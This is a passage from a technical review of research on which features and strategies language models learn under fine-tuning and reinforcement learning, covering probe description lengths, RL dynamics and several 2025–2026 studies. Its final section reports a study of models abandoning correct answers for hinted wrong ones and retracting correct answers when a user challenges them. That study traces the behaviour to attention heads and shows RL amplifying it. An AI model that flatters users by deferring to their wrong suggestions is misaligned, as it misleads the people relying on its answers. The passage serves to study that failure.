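Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts. The representation part depends on how similar the model's final feature vectors are in the two contexts, and the gradient part depends on how training changes those vectors. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, the cosine similarity between feature vectors from different samples averaged 0.61, with a minimum of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When all the similarities are positive, the representation part gives a rewarded token the largest boost in every context, not only where it was rewarded.

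This part of the update therefore teaches the model little about when to use a token, and mostly makes it more confident in what it already writes. In the experiments, the probabilities for the first token of a response became steadily more concentrated over RL training, and responses became more alike. Only the gradient part can teach the model to distinguish more finely between prompts. The final layer, which turns feature vectors into token scores and helps to shape the gradient part, also finished changing sooner than the rest of the network.

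The paper does not test a choice between two features, so its relevance to the extractability hypothesis is inferred. If most of an update spreads to all prompts, the easiest policy to learn should be one that writes the same sentiment for every prompt. To do better, the policy must separate prompts by some feature, which is easier if that feature already produces large differences between feature vectors. This might partly explain GPT-2's result on the whitespace task, although the rewards there already favoured a policy that ignored the prompt, and Cruz and colleagues did not measure the kernel.

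The formula also implies a form of gradient starvation. Once the model gives the sampled token a probability of 0.99, the push on that token is only a hundredth of the reward. A policy that has learned to write confidently positive text after the word "review" will therefore learn little more about the score from "both" prompts. It could learn about the score from s-only prompts, but only if it still sometimes writes negative text there for the reward to reinforce. A supervised model doesn't have this problem, because it trains on the correct answer even if it would never have produced it. RL's dependence on sampling also affects which whole strategies it can strengthen (see the later discussion of larger models).

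## Is extractability a cause of feature use, or only a correlate?

Gradient descent gives a plausible reason extractability could decide which feature a model uses, but the experiments with language models did not test this directly. Lovering and colleagues measured how extractable each feature was and then observed which one the model used. They did not change a feature's extractability, and they say they have not established a causal relationship. The measure might partly record the outcome it is supposed to predict. Or some other property might make a feature both easy to extract and likely to be used.

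### A partly circular measure

To measure a feature's description length, Lovering and colleagues trained a classifier "without freezing any parameters", so every weight in BERT could change as the classifier learned to detect, say, a singular noun before the verb. To test the hypothesis, they trained the same pretrained BERT, with the same learning rate and batch size, on sentences where both the singular noun and the grammatical rule fitted the labels. They describe this second classifier as "the same classifier trained with different data".

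So a short description length partly means that fine-tuning learns the feature quickly when no other feature fits the labels. The finding is then close to the claim that the feature a network learns fastest alone is also the one it learns first when other features fit the labels too. In the two-feature model from the previous section, being learned fastest alone and being learned first alongside another feature are nearly equivalent, because a feature's squared strength determines both how fast the network learns it alone and how much it contributes when the other feature is present.

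The LSTM in the number-sequence experiments had no pretraining, so its description lengths can only measure how quickly an untrained network learns each rule. The same relationship between extractability and feature use held there, so it does not depend on pretraining, and the BERT results may also reflect learning speed more than BERT's representations.

Freezing the pretrained weights, as Voita and Titov did, would better separate extractability from feature use because the probe could then use only what the representations already contain. The closest comparison of this kind does not favour a causal explanation. In the RoBERTa models that Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues probed with frozen weights, description lengths had mostly stopped falling before the preference for linguistic rules appeared.

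It is unclear whether the objection applies equally to the reinforcement learning study. Cruz and colleagues write that they measured description length the same way, with five random seeds per feature, but they do not say whether they froze any parameters. Either way, the objection is weaker in their case because the measurement and the outcome came from different kinds of training. Their classifier learned from correct labels, whereas the policy learned from rewards for text it had written.

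### What the objection leaves standing

Lovering and colleagues measured how easily a network could extract each feature in a task where the other feature could not help, then used the results to predict what happens when both features fit the labels. The prediction could still have failed, because how quickly a network learns each feature alone does not logically determine how it uses them together. In the two-feature model, a network trained on any counterexamples eventually drops the spurious feature, however quickly it would have learned that feature alone. A network can also combine the features, as the LSTM did when it recognised the target only if the symbol 2 was also present.

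The description lengths also predicted roughly how many counterexamples a model needed before it changed its rule. A developer could therefore measure the description lengths of two features before fine-tuning and estimate whether the training data contain enough counterexamples. But the developer could make a good forecast this way and still not know whether making a feature easier to extract would change the result.

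Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, in effect turn the objection into a definition of what probes should measure. They argue that probes should measure how much inductive bias a representation provides for a particular task, instead of how much linguistic information it contains, a question that has led to paradoxical results. Using a Bayesian framework they propose for this, they find that for some tasks fastText, an older system of word vectors, can give a better inductive bias than BERT.

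A standard identity connects the Bayesian approach to description length. Before seeing any labels, a Bayesian model assigns a probability to the whole list of labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the inputs $x$, averaging over all the rules it considers possible. The chain rule of probability splits the cost of encoding that list into one term per label:

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n}\mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}, x)$$

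This has the same form as the prequential code, with one label per block. A model with a suitable inductive bias predicts well after few examples and so gets a short code. The match is only approximate for neural networks, because gradient descent finds one set of weights instead of averaging over many.

On this view, a short description length goes with a strong bias towards a feature because description length measures that bias. Lovering and colleagues take a similar position when they suggest treating probes as measures of a representation's inductive biases. Whether biases measured one feature at a time predict which of two competing features a model will use is then an empirical question. The correlations suggest that they often do, but do not show where the biases come from.

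### Simplicity as a common cause

Features differ in more than extractability. "Contains the word *not*" involves one word, while subject-verb agreement relates two words that may be far apart. A network might favour the first feature for some reason connected with its simplicity, and it might also have a short description length. Extractability would then predict which feature the network uses without being the cause.

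The description lengths that Lovering and colleagues publish suggest that extractability may be only a correlate of feature use. The ratios MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) rank the 20 pairs of features similarly in BERT and GPT-2, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. The rankings should differ much more if extractability mostly reflected what a particular model had learned in pretraining. Most of the variation in the ratios therefore seems to come from the features and the sentences, which were the same for both models, although similar pretraining could also produce similar ratios.

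One exception is a dataset in which the target is agreement between a verb and its subject, and the spurious feature is agreement between the verb and the nearest noun. The ratio is 2.7 in BERT but 0.75 in GPT-2, so which feature is easier to extract depends on the model. Pairs like this offer a better test, because the features stay the same while their extractability changes. But BERT and GPT-2 also differ in design and pretraining data, and either could affect which feature they use.

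### Easy to extract but less used

Fine-tuned models show more directly that extractability and use can come apart. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied methods that train a model to rely less on a known shortcut. The methods use a second, weaker model that tends to learn the shortcut, and then adjust the main model's training according to the weaker model's predictions. One of them, debiased focal loss, gives each example the loss

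$$-(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\log p_m$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model assign to the correct answer. Suppose $\gamma = 2$. If the weak model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the example gets a weight of 0.01. If it gives only 0.1, the weight is 0.81, or 81 times as much. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

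The researchers fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and two other datasets, then trained a linear probe on the frozen representations to detect the shortcut. They report compression, the length of a uniform code divided by the length of the prequential code, so higher compression means the shortcut is easier to extract. The table shows some of their results for word overlap on MNLI. The accuracy is for HANS pairs in which all the words overlap but the first sentence does not entail the second.

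| Model | Compression of word overlap | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Debiased by product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Debiased by confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Debiased by focal loss | 4.8 | 75.3% |

All of the debiased models did better than the ordinary one on these pairs, yet word overlap was easier to extract from their representations, possibly because a model has to detect overlap to make more cautious predictions on overlapping pairs. The increase seems specific to the shortcut, since nine other linguistic properties were about as easy to extract after debiasing as after ordinary fine-tuning.

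The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, another inference dataset, two of the methods improved accuracy on HANS while making overlap slightly harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did (compression of 4.2 and 4.1, against 4.6). Robustness and compression correlated positively in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut (0.29 to 0.76) and negatively in the other (−0.26). Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level by the usual test. Mendelson and Belinkov found more convincing evidence within a single method, where overlap became more extractable when they raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 4.

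This is compatible with the extractability hypothesis, which concerns how easy a feature is to extract *before* fine-tuning. All the fine-tuned models started from the same pretrained BERT, where overlap had a compression of 1.9. They came to rely on overlap to different degrees because their training objectives weighted the counterexamples differently, much as changing the s-only rate would. But the study shows that we cannot determine whether a fine-tuned model relies on a feature by probing it. It also shows that causation can run the other way, since fine-tuning itself changed how extractable the feature was.

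### The same features, with different results

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) provides a second example from a different task, judging whether the same team of researchers wrote two passages. The models started from the same pretrained network, ModernBERT, and had the same training data and loss. They differed mainly in how they compared the passages. Mean pooling averages the representations of all the words in each passage and compares the two averages. Late interaction compares individual words, matching each one with the most similar word in the other passage.

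The researchers trained linear probes on every layer to predict features of writing style. The table shows each probe's best $R^2$, the share of the feature's variation it predicted. It also shows recall, the share of all correct matches that a model placed in its top 20 results.

| Model | Recall in top 20 | $R^2$ for word length | $R^2$ for frequency of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 12.1% | 0.575 | 0.496 |
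| Late interaction | 48.5% | 0.580 | 0.496 |
| E5, not trained on authorship | 16.7% | 0.576 | 0.496 |

Probes could read the features equally well from all three models, including E5, a general-purpose search model. Yet late interaction found four times as many matches as mean pooling.

To see where the two fine-tuned models formed their judgements, Kulumba and colleagues gave each model a passage by different authors and replaced its representations at one layer with those of the matching passage. This produced the right ranking in over 75% of cases from layer 10 onward in the model using mean pooling, but only from layer 16 in the one using late interaction. They attribute the difference to the gradients. Mean pooling spreads the training signal evenly over every word, so the network must gather information about authorship early enough for it to survive averaging. Late interaction sends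 the signal only to the words that match best, so the network can keep refining them in later layers.

The nearly identical probe scores may conceal differences in extractability. The probes averaged over the words in each passage, even for late interaction, so they could have missed the information in individual words that late interaction uses. They also measured final accuracy instead of description length, and similar accuracies can hide large differences in the effort of learning a feature, as they did for ELMo. The patching experiment shows where information about authorship affects the ranking, but not whether that information is word length, punctuation or something the probes did not test.

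The study also measured features after fine-tuning and compared models with different ways of scoring, whereas the extractability hypothesis compares two features in one training set-up. The study suggests that a probe of frozen representations can miss how the rest of the model uses them. Lovering and colleagues' measure accounts for that use, because it puts the same kind of classifier on top of the network as the final test does. This probably helps the measure predict what a model will learn in fine-tuning, but it also opens the measure to the charge of circularity.

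### Changing how easy a feature is to detect

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) came closer to a causal test by changing a feature's extractability. They studied why a language model may learn a fact in one language and fail to recall it in another. They trained small transformers, typically with about 2 million parameters, on invented facts about when and where people were born and died. The facts appeared in two artificial languages, which had different sentence templates but shared the names, cities and years. They then tested whether a model could recall a fact in the language in which it had not seen that fact.

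All of the models could recall facts almost perfectly in the original language, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. The models that did well had formed similar representations of a fact in both languages early in training. The others had separated the facts by language.

The feature here is the language of the sentence. It can help the model guess an answer, because some cities and years appear more often in one language, but it doesn't make a fact true. In the standard set-up, the model reads whole words, and almost every word reveals the language. Blum and colleagues made the language harder to detect by having the model read one character at a time, with all the templates in lower case. In another version, the model still read one character at a time, but they put the second language's templates in capitals, which made the language easy to detect again.

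When the same share of facts was presented in both languages, the lower-case models consistently recalled the most facts across languages, and the models with capitals separated their representations by language more strongly. The two versions had the same facts, wording and method of splitting text, and differed only in letter case. This is fairly good evidence that making a feature easier to detect can change what a network learns.

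However, changing the letter case may have had another effect. A network represents "a" and "A" as different symbols, so when one language uses capitals, the network cannot apply what it learns about the characters in one language's templates to the other's. Recall across languages might then worsen because the languages share fewer symbols, even if the model never relies on language as a cue. This explanation is less likely to account for the whole effect, because the researchers found a similar benefit when they made language harder to detect by adding more templates.

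They also changed how informative the language was, which is closer to changing the evidence. They added the same number of new facts to two copies of a dataset, making the frequencies of cities and years more equal between the languages in one copy and less equal in the other. Recall across languages was worse when the frequencies were less equal.

These experiments concern training from scratch, so they support the general idea that ease of detection affects learning more strongly than they support the specific claim about fine-tuning. Blum and colleagues also controlled ease of detection by how they designed the text. It would be useful to know how many bits each change to the text adds to the description length, and whether the same number of bits has the same effect in a pretrained model.

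### General structure and specific features

Even if extractability matters, estimating it from how well a model has learned its pretraining data overall can fail. Li (2026) shows why in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or different from the training data.) Li pretrained small transformers on sequences with a long background pattern followed by six tokens. In some sequences, the last tokens followed a rule about whether two symbols belonged to the same group, and the later task was to apply this rule.

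Dataset A had a rich, repetitive background, but the rule held in only 10% of its sequences. Dataset B had a simpler background, and the rule held in 95%. Li scored the models by how well they predicted unseen pretraining sequences, then froze them and trained a probe on the rule. The test sequences had altered backgrounds.

| Random seed | Advantage of A on the pretraining score | Advantage of B in probe accuracy (percentage points) |
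|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.24 | −0.6 |
| 123 | 1.24 | 24.9 |
| 456 | 1.22 | 47.4 |

The pretraining score favoured A every time, but the probe did better with B for two of the three seeds. When Li made the rule equally common in both datasets but left the backgrounds different, A kept its advantage on the pretraining score (1.27 on average), while the difference in probe accuracy shrank to 0.6 points.

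Some of B's advantage may come from the probe's training data. Li trained the probe on labels from the pretraining set, so only about 5,000 of the 50,000 sequences followed the rule in dataset A, compared with about 47,500 in dataset B. The probe for A might therefore have done worse even if the representations were equally good.

The result does not contradict the extractability hypothesis, because the pretraining score measures everything a model has learned, whereas MDL(*s*) and MDL(*t*) each concern one feature. A rich background can improve the overall score without making the relevant rule any easier to learn. The intended feature is therefore not necessarily easier to extract from a better language model, or from one with more pretraining.

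### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would change only how extractable a feature is before fine-tuning, keep the fine-tuning data fixed, and test whether the model's use of the feature changes. Lovering and colleagues suggest doing this with intermediate training, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They cite earlier work suggesting that training on parsing (identifying a sentence's grammatical structure) might make grammatical features easier to extract.

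For instance, researchers could train some copies of BERT to detect subject-verb agreement, and train control copies on the same sentences for the same time but with labels for an unrelated feature. They would measure both description lengths in every copy, then fine-tune all the copies on the same ambiguous sentences and find the s-only rate at which each one drops the shortcut. Every copy would face the same pair of features, so the simplicity of the features could not explain a difference between the copies. The experiment would need many runs, since even identical copies of BERT can learn very different rules from the same data.

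Intermediate training could also teach a model to answer "yes" when the verb agrees, which would help with the final task for a reason other than extractability. To check this, the researchers could reverse the labels for half of the copies, so that agreement means "no". If extractability is the cause, those copies should also need fewer counterexamples than the controls.

A more direct method would be to find the direction in BERT's representations that corresponds to agreement and strengthen or weaken the signal along it, much as Hermann and colleagues multiplied a feature's signal in artificial data. Rescaling would leave the information in the representation unchanged, so any effect on the final rule would have to come from how easily the network can use that information.

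Under the two-feature model, if the spurious feature is three times as strong as the target, doubling the target's strength should reduce the s-only rate needed for the switch by a factor of roughly 5.6. Although this is only a rough estimate, a large change in the target's description length should clearly change the rate. If the rate stayed the same as in the control copies, extractability would be only a correlate of feature use. If it fell, the researchers could compare description lengths with frozen and unfrozen weights to see whether the change came from what BERT already represented or from how quickly its weights could adapt.

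## Which strategies does reinforcement learning bring out in larger models?

In the experiments with BERT and GPT-2, a model could use either of two properties of its input. RL in larger models also changes the model's strategies, meaning the ways it produces outputs. For example, a model might solve a maths problem by writing a program or by reasoning in words, and it might defend a correct answer or adopt the user's wrong one.

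"Easy for the model" can therefore mean two things. A feature of the prompt is easy if it has high extractability, meaning the model can learn to detect it from little data. A strategy is easy if it has high prior probability, meaning the model already uses it often before fine-tuning. In the film-review task, extractability is how readily GPT-2 detects the word "review", and prior probability is how often it writes positive text before fine-tuning. Either kind of ease can occur without the other. A model may easily detect that a prompt is in capital letters but respond as it would to any other prompt, and it may open most of its answers with a summary whatever the prompt contains.

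Research on RL in larger models has mostly measured strategies. None of the studies discussed here compares the description lengths of two features, so they provide considerable evidence about prior probability but only indirect evidence about extractability. Most of their models are probably far smaller than the systems that leading companies deploy.

### Why common strategies grow first

Suppose that a policy picks strategy $i$ with probability $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$, where $\theta_i$ is a score that training adjusts. If strategy $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the average reward is $J=\sum_j \pi_j r_j$, and gradient ascent changes each score at the rate

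$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The term in brackets favours strategies that earn more than average. The factor $\pi_i$ favours common strategies, because the model can learn about a strategy only when it samples it. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the average reward is 0.74:

| Strategy | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Rate of change of score |
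|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.0540 |
| B | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.0052 |
| Everything else | 0.08 | 0 | −0.74 | −0.0592 |

A's score rises about ten times as fast as B's, although B earns more reward. B's probability falls at first because the probabilities must add up to 1 and A's rises so much. If "everything else" counts as a single strategy and training follows the exact gradient, B drops from 2% to about 0.8% before it recovers. A passes 95% after about 12 units of training time, while B overtakes A only after roughly 700. A developer who stopped training between those two points would have a policy that nearly always uses the second-best strategy.

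Real training is more likely to miss a rare strategy such as B, because it estimates the gradient from samples instead of computing it exactly. With eight responses per prompt, the chance that at least one of them uses B is about 15% at the start and 6% when B is at its rarest. A strategy with a probability of zero never grows.

We could convert the starting probabilities into code lengths of 0.15 bits for A and 5.6 bits for B. These measure how surprising the model's own output is, so they differ from the description lengths used so far, which measure how many labelled examples the model needs to detect something in the prompt.

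RL also slows down when rewards hardly vary. Razin, Zhou and colleagues prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes if the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses is low, even if the average reward is far from the maximum. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.22 at the start and about 0.05 when B is at its rarest. Rewards also hardly vary on very hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses contain a success, and the other groups have no differences in reward for GRPO to use.

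Razin and colleagues found that RL did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets with more of these low-variation prompts. The most promising remedy they tried was to precede RL with a supervised stage, which needed few steps and few labelled examples. This presumably works by making rewarded responses common enough for the model to sample them.

### When one format takes over

To test how prior probability affects RL, researchers need to know what a model was pretrained on, and the developers of many open models don't publish this. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text and up to three collections of solved problems. They could tell which collection a model was imitating by the format of its answers. Solutions in TinyGSM are Python functions that all have the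 same name, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are Python code between special tags, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language.

They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. These are four of the runs:

| Parameters | Solved problems in pretraining | Formats before RL | Main format after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
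| 150 million | All three collections | Mixed | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 four times | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | Similar to the row above | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion | All three collections | Mixed, with ordinary language the rarest | Ordinary language |

One format came to dominate in each run. In the first run, this happened within a single pass through the training problems, which was also when accuracy rose most.

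Neither a format's initial frequency nor its initial accuracy is enough to predict which format the model will settle on. In the second run, the model began with mostly OpenMathInstruct1 answers and ended with TinyGSM, which was usually the most accurate format for models of this size. In the third run, TinyGSM answers were again more accurate at the start, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1. Its accuracy fell near the end of training and finished lower than in the second run.

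The 1-billion-parameter model is even harder to explain with the formula. Before RL, ordinary language was its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM. If each format had kept a fixed reward, the score for ordinary language could not have risen faster than the score for TinyGSM. The most likely explanation is that the rewards changed because the larger model got better at reasoning in words as it trained. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in words, while the smaller one relies on simpler code. The outcome therefore seems to depend on how much a model can improve at a strategy, as well as on how common and successful the strategy is at first.

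RL also standardized details that could not affect the reward. One small model was pretrained only on TinyGSM, in which each program repeats the question in a comment. The model had used two styles of quotation mark around that comment, and after RL it used only one.

The training method affected how much one format came to dominate the model's answers. PPO penalises the model for moving away from the original model, and when this penalty was ten times as strong, the model still wrote some answers in ordinary language. Expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the original model on correct answers that the model has generated, produced only a mild shift towards one format. Zhao and colleagues think this is because every round restarts from the original model.

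These results concern prior probability and provide very little evidence about extractability. GSM8K problems are all of one general kind, so a model can use the same format throughout and doesn't need to detect any feature of the prompt to choose it.

### When different problems need different strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, created a task in which no single strategy works well on every problem. It uses arithmetic on 11 numbers, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, and replaces the numbers with symbols such as "e7". In evaluation problems, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In inversion problems, it is given the result instead and must find the starting number. Forward reasoning, which applies the operations in order, suits evaluation, while backward reasoning, which undoes them from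 last to first, suits inversion.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B forward reasoning, backward reasoning, or a random mixture of the two, on problems with two to five steps. They then applied GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems before and after RL:

| Strategies taught | Evaluation | Inversion | All |
|---|---|---|---|
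| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The model that knew both strategies learned within about 40 steps to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. When the researchers made evaluation problems 90% of the RL training set, about 90% of the model's answers used forward reasoning. The model was choosing its strategy according to the type of problem, but someone who only counted strategies would conclude that RL had amplified one strategy, as in *Echo Chamber*.

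This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' findings. A policy can converge on one strategy when it works well enough for every prompt, but performs better using several when different strategies suit different prompts.

This result bears more clearly on extractability than the other results on strategies, because the model must detect the problem type before it can choose a strategy. But the type was probably very easy to detect, since inversion prompts mention an unknown element and ask "What is x?", while evaluation prompts do neither. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not vary how easy the type was to detect.

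They could do so by disguising the type of problem so that a model needed many labelled examples to recognise it. The extractability hypothesis predicts that RL would then take longer to match strategies to problems, and might first settle on one strategy for every problem. The prior-probability explanation predicts no difference, as long as the model still starts out using each strategy half the time.

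In these experiments, RL did not teach models a strategy they lacked. Models that knew only one strategy improved on the problems it suited and made almost no progress on the others. RL also helped the model solve longer chains of problems, but only if supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it could solve the individual parts.

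### Building strategies from smaller steps

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) found that RL did produce strategies that pretraining lacked. The researchers invented a grammar in which a letter can expand into a string of letters, and each such string can contract back into only one letter. They pretrained a transformer on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the format of the answer and the final letter.

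Some problems needed too many contractions to fit within the limit. A model can stay within the limit by combining steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. Pretraining contained no combined steps.

Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve problems at this level within 16 attempts. Combined steps became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500.

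This is compatible with the principle that RL can reinforce only what the model samples. In 60% of the training problems, the ordinary solution was within the limit, and in another 20% it was only one step too long. The model is far more likely to sample a single combined step by chance than a complete solution to a hard problem. Once RL has reinforced the combined step on easier problems, the model can use it on harder ones.

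Many of the shortcuts that a model stumbles on are invalid, however, and the reward did not check intermediate steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and most of the shortcuts it produced were invalid. The researchers explain the difference by considering how GRPO treats one kind of step. If $n$ of $G$ responses to a prompt succeed, and the step occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, GRPO changes its probability in the direction of

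$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose that four of eight responses succeed and that an invalid step occurs in two of the successes and three of the failures. The difference between the step's rates in successes and failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the step from the two successes. Like s-only examples in supervised training, the failures count against the shortcut, but the model has to generate them itself.

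Pretraining still determined what RL could produce. Combined steps appeared earlier and more often when the pretraining chains contained long runs of consecutive contractions. In a control with about the same total number of contractions, but more scattered, RL produced few combined steps. The model needed practice at continuing a reduction as well as knowledge of the individual rules.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to remove one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each circuit. The ordinary solutions to these circuits did not fit within the limit, and the model had rarely solved any of them before reinforcement learning,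 even with 1,024 attempts.

The model also used a combined simplification that it had neither seen nor needed in training, and used it correctly on seven of nine circuits where it applied. But it never used another simplification, which had a different structure, on the 11 circuits where that one would have helped. The new strategies closely resembled those that RL had rewarded.

### Why the studies disagree

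Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that RL can build new strategies, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw none. Several differences between their experiments could explain this.

The grammar strongly favoured combined steps, because they could earn a reward on the hardest problems and ordinary contractions could not. $J$ was close to zero on those problems, so even a rare success had a large advantage. The model's pretraining had also included chains of contractions, which gave it most of what it needed to learn combined steps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model, which failed to learn chaining, had no chained problems to build on. Its failure resembles the result of the control in which contractions were scattered, so the two studies may agree on this point.

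Training time and the penalty for change also differed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps with a penalty coefficient of 0.05. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained for well over 10,000 iterations with a coefficient of 0.001, and combined steps did not increase sharply until about iteration 5,000. The training lengths are not directly comparable, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues' runs could have been too short for anything new to appear.

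A wider dispute concerns whether RL helps a model solve problems that it could not solve before, or only makes it more reliable on those it could. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, argue that the answer depends on which problems researchers use for training and testing. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems for 512 steps, using the full dataset, only the problems that the model found hard, or only the easy ones. They then measured the share of test problems that each model could solve at least once in 128 attempts:

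| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full dataset | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Training on easy problems reduced this share on all three tests. The gains from training on hard problems are too small to mean much by themselves, since 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500 is about one problem.

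Longer training on hard problems gives better evidence. When the researchers continued training to 2,048 steps, the model solved fewer problems overall but more of those the original model had never solved. The average hid these gains because the model was forgetting how to solve easier ones. In a domain where the original model could solve very little, the model would have less to forget, and the same kind of training would look like a clear expansion of ability.

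Nguyen and colleagues attribute this pattern to a primacy bias, meaning that the model relies too heavily on what it learned first. They approximated several published models by assuming that training had changed the outputs linearly, with the starting model's gradients held fixed. They measured the mismatch between each model and its approximation with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.04 to 0.13 for the four models trained with RL, and 12.7 and 17.9 for the two trained with supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models had different training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

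The near-linear behaviour connects this study to extractability. If RL leaves the neural tangent kernel almost unchanged, the model should learn fastest the patterns that the kernel already favours, as the theory of feature reuse suggests. When the researchers made some handwritten digits rarer in pretraining, the kernel matched those digits' labels less well and RL took longer to learn them.

However, when a digit is rare in pretraining, the network has worse features for recognising it. The network also seldom gives that digit as an answer, so RL has few correct answers to reward. The maths experiment has the same ambiguity, because the researchers defined a hard problem as one the model usually got wrong. Either low extractability or the low prior probability of a correct solution could slow learning.

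### Following a hint in the prompt

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions and included in the prompt a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". They also tried three other kinds of hint, including an irrelevant fact about a wrong option and a fake earlier answer from the model. Models that had answered correctly without a hint often switched to the wrong option when given one. People often blame this behaviour on the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

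The researchers looked for the attention heads that caused the models to switch answers. Attention heads are transformer components that move information between positions in the text. Resetting eight heads to their outputs without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers in three models, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Largely the same heads were responsible for the effect of all four kinds of hint, although in a 14-billion-parameter model the effect was spread across more heads.

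These heads already existed in the pretrained models, most of which followed hints when the question was in plain text. Copying the relevant weights from a pretrained model into its assistant version barely changed how often the assistant switched answers. On plain-text questions, assistant training reduced switching in four of six models.

The pretrained models seldom followed hints in chat format because most of them could hardly answer questions in that format. After Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a hint, it followed hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Even without further training, putting eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised the rate of switching from 22% to 69% on one set of questions. The added dialogue didn't change the model's weights, so the pretrained model must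 already have had the mechanism for following hints.

Gupta and colleagues studied two series of models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, in which the last training stage was RL with rewards based on automatic checks of the model's answers. They measured how much a hint raised the probability of the wrong option before and after this stage. The hint's effect grew in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

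They then swapped attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, between the pre-RL and post-RL models. Swapping the patterns in six middle layers moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level. This held in both directions for the smallest Tulu and OLMo models, which have 8 and 7 billion parameters.

There are several reasons not to over-read the swap:

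- **A failed control.** The researchers had decided in advance that the six layers must have more than twice the effect of the strongest control. Tulu failed this test, because some random sets of layers moved 63% to 74% of the difference. All of these sets included layer 17, which holds an important head. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and then ran 20 new controls for each model that avoided the layers with known heads. All of them moved less than 30%.
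- **Other missed criteria.** When they tested different hints, one random control for Tulu moved 47% of the difference. In a related test, a user challenged the model's correct answer. Resetting the heads reversed 44% of Llama's retractions, short of the 50% that the researchers had set as their threshold.
- **No effect at 70 billion parameters.** The change in the largest Tulu model was −0.001, with a margin of error of 0.002. But RL had changed this model's weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter model, so the result says little about RL at that scale.

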